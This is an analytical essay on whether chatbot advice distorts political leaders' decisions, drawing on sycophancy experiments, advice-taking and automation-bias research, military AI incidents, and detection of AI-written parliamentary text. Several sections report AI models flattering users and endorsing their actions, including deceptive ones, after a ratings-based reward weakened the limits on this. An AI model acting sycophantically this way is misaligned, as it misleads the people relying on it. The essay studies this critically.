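In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, including approval for someone who said he had stopped taking his medication, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes, it said, had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could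 make the problem worse in some cases.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. A leader who judges a chatbot by how much she likes using it could make the same mistake, and she would have no expert testers to warn her.

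The withdrawal dealt with an extreme version that anyone could recognise. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested a milder kind in 557 people, who had to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. They gave their guess, and a chatbot supplied more examples. In one condition, the researchers told the chatbot to choose examples that fitted the user's guess. In another, they used an OpenAI model without those instructions, and its behaviour was indistinguishable. People who got random examples of the true rule discovered it about five times as often as people who used the unmodified chatbot.

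The paper explains mathematically how this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose there are two possible rules, a narrow one that allows 10 sequences and a broad one that allows those 10 and 30 others. The user thinks the rules are equally likely and guesses the narrow one. If she believes the examples are random, each one that fits the narrow rule is four times as likely under that rule (1 in 10) as under the broad one (1 in 40). After three such examples the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1, and she is 98% sure of the narrow rule. But suppose the chatbot picks sequences that fit her guess whatever the true rule is. Then, although every example is correct and the chatbot never praises her, the examples give her no evidence about which rule is true, and she should still be only 50% sure.

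A prime minister could make the same mistake by asking a chatbot for cases in which a policy like hers succeeded. It might give her five real ones, but she can learn very little from them unless she knows how many failures it left out.

The 105 people in the experiment who used the unmodified chatbot became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds, which is a small effect by the usual convention, and individuals varied widely. The experiment also used number puzzles, which are very different from political questions, where people have opinions to defend.

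### What agreement does to the person who receives it

Two sets of experiments come closer to a leader's situation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read a description of a personal conflict and imagined themselves in it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got sycophantic answers and others got answers that sided with them less readily. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers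 higher and were more willing to use it again.

The sycophantic answers were significantly less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may be part of the explanation. This would matter to a leader who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a coalition partner or a foreign president, because she has to predict how the other side will react. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do about friends, relatives and the like, not what they did. A politician also often has reasons to make peace with someone she still thinks is wrong.

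In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme opinions and more certainty about them. Conversations with a chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

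People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. This makes it less likely that users will notice flattery and discount it. Rathje and colleagues also found that one-sided facts drove the increase in extremity and certainty, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If that is right, a company could remove the compliments from its chatbot without preventing most of the harm. For example, a neutrally worded list of legal provisions that all support the president would endanger his judgement more than being told he had asked a brilliant question.

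These studies provide good evidence that chatbots often favour their users' views and that this can make people surer of themselves. They provide weaker evidence that the effect builds up over years, because the conversations were short. Some of them also compared a sycophantic chatbot with one set up to disagree, which few people would choose to use, so the difference between a sycophantic chatbot and one that gives ordinary balanced answers is probably smaller.

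### Would a powerful person be worse off?

No published experiment seems to have tested sycophantic AI on national leaders. Cheng and colleagues argue from their broad sample that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable or technically naive people. Presidents are therefore unlikely to be immune, but the study doesn't show whether power makes people more or less susceptible.

Chatbot flattery may be a greater risk for powerful people because other people already flatter them. A colleague may correct an ordinary user who gets bad encouragement from a chatbot, but a president whose aides keep quiet, as Kennedy's did over Cuba, may not hear the truth from anyone. Kim Min-ji reports that Lee Ki-in, who leads South Korea's small Reform Party, asked how few frank aides President Lee must have if he answered worries about neutrality with a chatbot's reply, and whether only the president and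 a chat window were left. This was an opponent's jibe, and outsiders don't know what the president's aides told him. But even a leader with a frank aide can overrule that aide by citing a chatbot's agreement, which will look like an independent opinion.

Saved chat history may add to the problem. Choi Eun-seok, a spokesman for the People Power Party, said that a user's past questions and opinions train the AI. A conversation doesn't usually retrain the model immediately, but a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can have a similar effect. A politician's history would contain unusually many opinions, since she may have used the same account to draft years of speeches. Even political leanings she never stated could affect the answers, as in the test with simulated liberals and conservatives.

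Leaders also ask many questions that assume the answer. By the time a decision reaches a president, he has often announced a position and needs an argument for it. Asking AI for one is legitimate, but he may later remember it as a second opinion. He can guard against this by also asking for the case against his position, but he may see no need to if he thinks he is only checking facts.

A chatbot's approval is less informative the more often the chatbot approves of bad plans. Suppose a leader thinks her plan is equally likely to be good or bad. If an honest adviser endorses 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, his endorsement raises the chance that her plan is good to 75%. If a sycophantic adviser endorses 90% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, his endorsement raises it to only 53%. His criticism is more informative, lowering the chance to 33%. A leader who knew these rates could still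 learn something from a sycophant by ignoring the praise and taking the doubts seriously. The danger is that she will trust a sycophant's praise as much as she should trust an honest adviser's.

Power also gives leaders some protection. Some have presumably learned to discount praise after meeting many flatterers, though the people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased. Leaders also get corrections that ordinary users don't, from polls, courts, budgets and elections. Without a sycophantic chatbot, a leader may instead rely on a sycophantic chief of staff, who knows the leader's vanities better and could be fired for disagreeing.

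Opponents and the press are probably the strongest protection. Within about a day of Lee's post, several opposition politicians and at least one reporter had asked the same chatbot their own questions and published its answers. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the Reform Party, asked, "why not just replace the president with Gemini?" Few chatbot users have their mistakes pointed out so quickly or by so many people. The exchange was more ridicule than argument, as Lim complains, but it showed the country that Gemini's answer wasn't the only one available.

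This protection comes late, however. Lee had already taken his position, and he defended it again the day after his post. The protection also worked only because he published the answer. Trump has declined to say how he uses AI, and the public did not learn that he had asked Grok about Maduro until months later, after the raid was over.

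## Whether powerful people follow advice or discount it

A sycophantic or slanted chatbot can mislead a leader only if she gives its answers some weight, and the four views assume different amounts. If AI is one more adviser, she compares its answers with other evidence and often rejects them. If the danger is drift, she accepts its recommendations more and more often. If the danger is a company that wants to influence her, she has to accept only a few slanted answers on the subjects the company cares about. If the danger is flattery, she accepts the answers that agree with her and dismisses the others, which would make her both stubborn and dependent.

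Psychologists' findings on advice-taking seem to conflict. In many experiments, people give advice too little weight, and powerful people give it even less. In others, people make obvious mistakes by following automated systems. Very few participants were politicians, so applying either result to a prime minister takes some care.

### How far advice moves people

The usual method is the judge-adviser experiment, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The "judge" is the person who has to decide. She estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. Experimenters measure how far she moved:

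weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a finance minister forecasts 2.0% growth, hears 3.0% from an adviser and settles on 2.3%, she has moved three-tenths of the way towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

In *Advice taking and decision-making*, Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed research which usually found that people discount advice, staying closer to their first estimate than they should. The average weight people give to advice is typically between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Another is that many people think they are better judges than others.

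Whether a weight of 0.3 is too low depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose the minister's errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The table shows the minister's average squared error at different weights, scaled so that ignoring the advice gives 100.

| Weight of advice | Adviser as accurate as she is | Adviser whose typical error is half of hers |
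|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 58 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 25 |

If a minister's adviser forecasts as well as she does, ordinary discounting adds little to her error, which is 58 when the lowest possible is 50. With the better adviser, ignoring her own forecast would give her half the error she gets by moving the usual 0.3 of the way towards the adviser's. Discounting therefore adds more error as AI forecasts improve. A minister who discounts all advice by habit also isn't exercising independent judgement, because she isn't rejecting any of it for a reason.

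The measure leaves out cases where the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula would divide by zero. This omission matters for leaders because a sycophantic chatbot supplies agreement, which can make a leader surer of her estimate without changing it. Averages can also hide how a leader uses advice. A leader with an average weight of 0.3 may move 30% of the way toward the advice each time, or she may ignore seven answers out of ten and fully accept the other three. A company that wanted to slant a few answers would have a much better chance of influencing the second kind of leader.

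The biggest gap is that participants in the experiment have to write down a first estimate, whereas someone who opens a chatbot before thinking about the question has no estimate to defend.

### What power adds

*The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies of whether powerful people take less advice. In one, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how much they took advice. Those with more power were rated as taking less advice. This survey can't show that power was the cause, because people who gain power may have been confident already. But two of the studies were experiments that made some participants feel more powerful than others, and those participants also discounted advice more. Higher confidence seemed to explain much of the effect. In the fourth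 study, the powerful participants' final estimates were less accurate.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, found that people with little or moderate power gave experts' advice more weight than novices', but people who felt very powerful discounted both. This was partly because they felt competitive towards their advisers, and encouraging them to feel cooperative made them give experts more weight. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had manipulated data in other papers, which she denies. See and colleagues separately found that power reduces advice-taking, so that conclusion doesn't depend on her work, but the findings about experts and competitiveness deserve more caution.

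These results support the spokesman's claim that Kristersson only wanted a rough idea. If powerful people barely adjust their views when human experts advise them, they seem unlikely to defer to a chatbot.

These findings may not apply to leaders who use AI. The power in these experiments was mild, often no more than the memory of having been in charge of someone, and nobody knows whether the effect keeps increasing up to the level of a head of government. Leaders may also be less competitive with a machine. A president may resist a foreign minister's advice because taking it would raise her standing at his expense. He has less reason to compete with a chatbot, which can't take credit or run against him. If he does compete with it less, power would make him discount its advice less than his ministers', and the chatbot would gain influence relative to them. His confidence would still make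 him discount its advice to some extent, but no experiment seems to have compared this effect with that of competitiveness.

### Aversion and appreciation

Before chatbots, researchers asked whether people treat advice differently when it comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had some participants watch an algorithm forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do in their course. All participants then bet on either the algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

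In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. When guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph, people moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought the same advice came from other people. The preference also appeared in other tasks, including predicting which songs would become hits.

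Much of the difference comes from whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants its errors, whereas participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* saw only its advice. The preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than someone else's. A leader, too, usually weighs advice against her own view.

Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work. These professionals relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. In the older research, this result comes closest to the situation of an adviser or minister, and it suggests that experts are more likely to discount good advice than to defer to it too much.

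Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This may partly explain why leaders seem comfortable when they describe their use of AI. A minister who prompts Claude four or five times and edits the result feels strongly in control, even if his edits change nothing important.

The systems in these studies, now outdated, gave a number without an explanation, and users couldn't argue with them. A chatbot gives reasons, answers objections and writes more fluently than most advisers, so Bonaccio and Dalal's point about people not knowing the adviser's reasons applies much less to it.

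### Following the system, and trusting its silence

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Engineers first noticed it in cockpits and control rooms, where people watch a system that is nearly always right.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on how people use automated systems and described two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt from the system. In one flight-simulator experiment, airline pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

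Parasuraman and Manzey discuss three causes of overreliance on automated systems. People save effort by using the system's output instead of searching for evidence. They believe the system's analysis is better than their own. They also put in less effort when they share a task with a machine, as they do when they share one with a colleague. People monitor an automated system less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts make these errors too, and neither practice nor instructions to check the output reliably prevent them.

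If a prime minister juggling several tasks reads a chatbot's one-page summary of forty departmental memos and moves on, she commits an error of omission if the summary leaves out the memo that warns of a strike. Judge-adviser experiments can't detect this error, because they measure how people respond to advice they have received. The discounting that See and colleagues found would not help her, since she could discount every recommendation on the page and still not know about the strike.

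Kahn and colleagues stress that organisations can strengthen or weaken automation bias. They compare the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis, and attribute the services' different reliance on automation to their training and doctrine. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A leader's office has similar practices, such as whether an aide must open the original memo before the leader receives the summary.

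### Advice that fits what officials think

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in government decisions and didn't find it. In their first experiment, Dutch participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert.

The next experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened with both human and algorithmic advice, so distrust of machines would not have prevented it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It undermines the hope that an algorithm will make officials more neutral, because even a neutral algorithm can lead to biased decisions if people follow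 it only when it suits them.

Those participants were citizens. The selective pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Many of them would have had in mind a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities used an algorithm in wrongly pursuing thousands of families over childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination and faulty algorithms. If they are right, a public failure can change how a whole administration treats AI advice, though the experiment doesn't show how long the alertness lasts.

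*‘Just like I thought’* (2023), an experiment with Dutch police officers, found a subtler form of selection. The officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explaining a recommendation did not make them trust it more. This is better than blind obedience, but an officer or leader who accepts advice only when she already agrees with it learns nothing from it. The effect resembles that of a sycophantic AI, except that the person, rather than the AI, filters out the disagreement.

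Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an AI system. Participants could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias was highest among those with a little more knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with the most.

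The participants were ordinary adults, so the result doesn't show what generals or ministers do. But leaders who have recently taken up chatbots may be near the peak of the curve, because they are no longer wary beginners and few have learned how a language model produces its answers. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience of AI. The curve supports this only if experience includes learning how the systems fail, and someone who uses a chatbot every day without checking its answers learns very little about that.

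### Cognitive surrender

Evidence about chatbots is newer. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people attempted puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

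In experiments by Shaw and Nave, participants could consult a chatbot, which hidden instructions made answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, at random. People consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding both their intuition and their reasoning.

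*“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that people accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning about 73% of the time and overruled it about 20% of the time. Other experiments added either time pressure or small payments for right answers and feedback. Payments and feedback helped people catch more mistakes but didn't eliminate cognitive surrender. People surrendered more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less, or scored lower on a reasoning test.

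The term "cognitive surrender" makes the behaviour sound worse than it was. People's accuracy rose 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell 15 points when it was wrong, so the chatbot would have raised average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. If it had been right half the time, the average gain would have been 5 points. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that surrender isn't always bad and that "the key issue is calibration". Worryingly, people rarely noticed which answers were wrong, although they could have checked each one with simple arithmetic.

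In a judge-adviser experiment, people make their own estimate before they get advice, and then stay close to it. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask a chatbot before they had worked anything out, and most of them then accepted the answer they got. People may therefore discount a chatbot's advice heavily if they think before they ask, but hardly at all if they don't.

Puzzles are also a poor model of politics because people don't have public positions on the answers. PsyPost quotes Shaw as calling the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". A president may accept a wrong legal citation as easily as these participants accepted wrong arithmetic, but still reject every answer that criticises his trade policy.

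### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated within the US military that wrongly said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard report.

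In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) recounts that armed personnel prepared to board a Chinese ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to CNN's requests for comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

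If the sources are right, the analyst made an error of commission. The commanders seem to have made a different mistake, which was to trust a report because it came in a familiar format. Nothing in the published account shows that they knew a chatbot had produced its central claim. Aversion to algorithms can't protect people who don't know they are reading an algorithm's output, so even a president who discounts AI advice whenever he sees it could order a boarding because of such a report.

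The episode also supports human checking, because officials examined the evidence and stopped in time. It doesn't show how often such errors happen, since errors that somebody caught get more publicity than accurate reports, and errors that nobody caught get none. Analysts also misidentified cargoes before they had chatbots. The episode does show that an unchecked AI answer has nearly led to a military operation at least once, in an organisation with professional analysts.

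### The school in Minab

The second case is the American strike that hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and an estimated 120 of the dead were children. The Pentagon investigated but did not publish its findings. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no final accounting, and members of Congress demanded the results that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

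Journalists have established the first cause fairly well. The school building had belonged to a neighbouring military base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the intelligence record still listed the site as military. According to Bloomberg's account, summarised in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), some analysts had noticed walls, a playground and separate entrances, but the information never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that also blames an analyst's missed note and unconnected systems.

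AI's contribution is much less clear. The military was using the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps to find targets. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not itself create targets. The newspaper reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame, and Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes AI's role as still unresolved in late October. In it, David Petraeus, a retired general, says he believes a human made the final decision, but he does not claim to have seen the findings.

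Leaving the final decision to a human would offer little reassurance, since automation bias affects the person deciding. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the greatest dangers in military AI come from how people rely on the systems, not from the technology alone.

Automation bias is one possible explanation. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards" and that relying on old imagery was common in military operations. If planners had picked the site by hand from the same outdated record, they might well have bombed the school too.

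One reported detail counts against automation bias. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that the alerts were embedded in the platform used to develop targets. If this is right, people discounted a correct automated prompt, and they may also have accepted a wrong recommendation from the same military software. Accepting a target and dismissing a warning both let the work continue.

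The best argument that AI mattered is the speed of the strikes. A Military Times article about the school puts the number of targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war at over 1,000. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven moved the process faster than people could check its steps. If re-verifying a target took one person an hour, re-verifying 1,000 in a day would take about 42 people working without a break. Planners could have checked many of the targets before the war, so the actual shortage of checkers may have been smaller. But when software makes a list longer and nobody adds checkers, each item gets less attention, even if the software is no less accurate than before.

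Central Command, which ran the campaign, later tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). This could help if the AI checks targets against new satellite images, but if it uses the same outdated record, it will repeat the mistake and make the target look independently confirmed.

Both cases are better evidence about the people who supply a leader's information than about leaders themselves, because neither shows a national leader taking advice from a chatbot. Those people had many tasks and little time, the conditions under which Parasuraman and Manzey would expect automation bias.

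### Why people both discount advice and surrender to it

Experts tend to discount a recommendation when they have time to consider it. The forecasters in *Algorithm Appreciation* stuck to their own methods, and so did the police officers. Expertise protects people much less from bad advice when they are busy and the system has usually been right, which is why trained pilots shut down healthy engines. Leaders are also experts on only a few subjects. A former finance minister might give little weight to an AI adviser's growth forecast but accept its account of Sudanese politics without question.

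Workload matters partly because rejecting advice takes effort. A leader who doubts a recommendation has to find a reason, ask someone or look something up. At the end of a long day, it is easier to accept the recommendation, or to ignore it and do what she had already planned. A heavy workload therefore pushes people towards whatever finishes the task, which isn't always following the AI's advice, as the ignored warnings in the Minab case suggest.

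Laboratory studies usually give advice to every participant, whereas people at work decide whether to seek it and from whom. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues reviewed 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found that laboratory experiments and observations in organisations formed two separate bodies of research. A leader who opens a chatbot has already decided that its answer may be useful, so she will probably discount it less than unrequested advice from an experimenter or a rival minister. Shaw and Nave let people choose whether to seek advice, and found that they accepted it far more often than they discounted it.

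Agreement may be the strongest of the four influences on questions where a leader has a public position. It explains how the same person can be both overconfident and over-reliant. Suppose an AI adviser agrees with a prime minister on 60 questions out of 100 and contradicts her on 40. She accepts the advice whenever it agrees with her, and gives way on only 4 of the disagreements. She has taken 64% of the advice, which might look like dependence, but changed only 4% of her decisions, which might suggest that AI hardly influenced her. Neither figure measures whether the agreement made her too sure of her position on the 60 questions where the AI agreed with her.

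The evidence therefore best supports a mixed picture. Powerful people probably resist AI advice on matters they know and care about, especially when it contradicts them. They are easier to influence on unfamiliar facts, through summaries, and on questions they hadn't thought about before asking. This fits the first view for the decisions leaders take most seriously, but their judgement could still drift in the many smaller ones. A company could also influence a leader more easily through a briefing on an obscure mineral treaty than by trying to change her mind about taxes.

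### An experiment on real officials

No published experiment seems to have given ministers, legislators or their closest advisers AI advice on the kind of decision they make, while varying whether the advice was right and whether it agreed with their own views. Such an experiment would settle much of the dispute. There are enough potential participants, since the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, many with little staff and some already using chatbots heavily.

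Each legislator would first state a position on several policy questions. Some weeks later, she would forecast the results of policies that other states had already tried, such as how far a tax credit raised employment. The states' names would be removed, but the researchers would know the actual results. Half of the participants would write down a forecast before seeing any advice, and the others would consult the AI adviser first. The researchers would randomly vary whether the advice was right and whether it supported the legislator's earlier position. Some participants would work through a few cases with ample time, and others would work through many under time pressure. Another group would receive the same text as a memo from legislative staff, with no mention of AI, to test whether the label matters.

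The views predict different results in three of these situations.

| | Right, but contradicts her | Wrong, and contradicts her | Wrong, but agrees with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is one more adviser | Often accepts | Often rejects | Often catches the error |
| Decisions drift to AI | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| AI flatters her | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

A company could influence a leader when she accepts wrong answers from its AI. The experiment could measure how often she accepts them, but not whether any company exploits this.

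The required samples are manageable. If the weight of advice varies between people with a standard deviation of about 0.36, a study with about 90 legislators in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15, the size of the gap between algorithmic and human advice in the photograph experiment. Testing whether that difference changes with workload would take about four times as many people, or roughly 740 in total. Giving each legislator several cases would reduce both figures.

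Recruiting politicians would be the hard part, and those who agreed to take part might be more careful than those who refused. All of them would know that researchers were watching. The researchers could not plant wrong advice in live decisions, so the stakes would be lower than in office. A single session also could not show changes over time. To measure those, researchers would have to bring the same legislators back after a year of using the AI adviser in their work and test them on a new set of wrong answers, alongside a group who had gone without it.

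## Whether AI-written speeches and AI-tested messages change what a politician thinks

A politician who asks an AI adviser to draft a speech isn't asking it what to think, so she may not weigh the draft as she would a recommendation. But every draft makes some arguments and leaves others out, and she will have to defend whatever she reads aloud. How much this matters depends partly on what share of politicians' text AI now writes.

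### How much parliamentary text comes from AI

The most detailed count of AI-generated text in parliaments concerns written documents. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish one, published between 2021 and April 2026. Euronews misreported this in its headline, *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026). Suvanto and colleagues chose written texts over transcripts of speech, and a Swedish motion is a member's proposal, not a law.

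The researchers started with 1,400 texts in each language from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were in general use. A language model summarised each text, and a model then wrote a full new text from the summary. A program compared the human and AI versions and gave every word and pair of words a weight, positive if AI used it more. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights of its words and word pairs and flags it as AI-written if the total is above zero. For example, "United Kingdom" counts towards AI because human authors more often wrote "UK". The result does not depend on any single word. When the researchers replaced seven terms in one AI-written passage, its score fell from about 13.6 to 2.9, still high enough to be flagged.

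| Share of texts flagged | Before ChatGPT | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK statements, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| UK statements, as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Swedish motions, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| Swedish motions, as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% |

The UK columns compare 2021 with the first four months of 2026, and the Swedish ones compare the 2021–22 and 2025–26 sessions. The researchers also searched the texts for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found no text that disclosed the use of AI.

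The UK and Swedish figures describe different people. Ministers make the UK statements, but their departments usually draft them, so the increase there may reflect civil servants' use of AI more than politicians'. Swedish motions come from members of parliament, many of whom have little staff. The Swedish figure for whole texts is also more reliable because it represents well over a hundred motions in the latest session, whereas 2.1% of the UK statements published in four months is only about half a dozen.

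A false positive is a human text that the program wrongly flags. Nearly all the flags in the "before ChatGPT" column must be false positives, because hardly anyone in parliament could have been using a language model then. If the program still wrongly flags 2.4% of human-written UK statements, the share that really contains an AI paragraph is

(15.5 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) = 13.4%

The same correction gives 8.5% for Sweden. The true shares are higher if the program misses some AI paragraphs, and lower if human writing has become more like AI writing since 2021, which is plausible because people pick up phrases from what they read. The UK share had already risen to 3.5% in 2022, but chatbots can't have had much to do with that small rise because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. The rise could be due to chance or a change in what ministers wrote about, but the later increase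 is too large for either explanation.

The Economist ran debate contributions of more than 100 words through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It reported in September 2026 that Pangram had flagged up to 20% of what members said in Canada's House of Commons in late 2025, the second-highest rate among the legislatures it compared (paNOW, *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons*, 2026). The figure was about 10% for the British House of Commons and higher for the House of Lords (Smith, *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, 2026). Smith, who reports on the Canadian parliament, at first thought the Canadian figure high. Detectors make mistakes, and Canadian members recite so many stock talking points that their speeches might sound machine-written anyway.

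A test on speeches from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, helps to answer that objection. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) ran the detector Pangram on 300 extracts from before ChatGPT and 300 later ones, matched by length and type of business. If stock phrases set off the detector, they should have done so in the older speeches too. Pangram flagged none of those, so its false-positive rate for speeches like these is probably below 1%. It flagged 43 of the later extracts (14.3%) as fully or partly AI-written. The share flagged was 1% for 2024–25, 15% for early 2026 and 27% after the Welsh election that year. Allen warns that he did not choose the extracts to represent all debate and could test only speeches in English, but the increase is still much too steep to be noise.

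Even a good detector is less reliable about one politician than about a parliament. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written speeches and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 speeches, the detector flags 90 of those and 18 human ones, so 83% of its flags are right. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000, it flags 9 of those and about 20 human ones, so most of its flags are wrong. People do worse than such a detector. In the experiments that Suvanto and colleagues cite, they typically told AI text from human text with 50% to 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. Yet Amber Hulse, the South Dakota senator who uses AI for almost everything, told The Washington Post that your ears "start to pick up" speeches that AI clearly wrote.

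### Who used the chatbot?

As with Wildberger's speeches in Germany, correctly flagging a speech as AI-written doesn't show who prompted the AI. Canadian members often read out lines from their leaders' offices, and civil servants write backbenchers' speeches on some bills. A member could therefore deliver an AI-written speech without having used a chatbot or knowing that anyone else had. Even a visible slip reveals little, as shown by three cases from 2026 in which people were caught.

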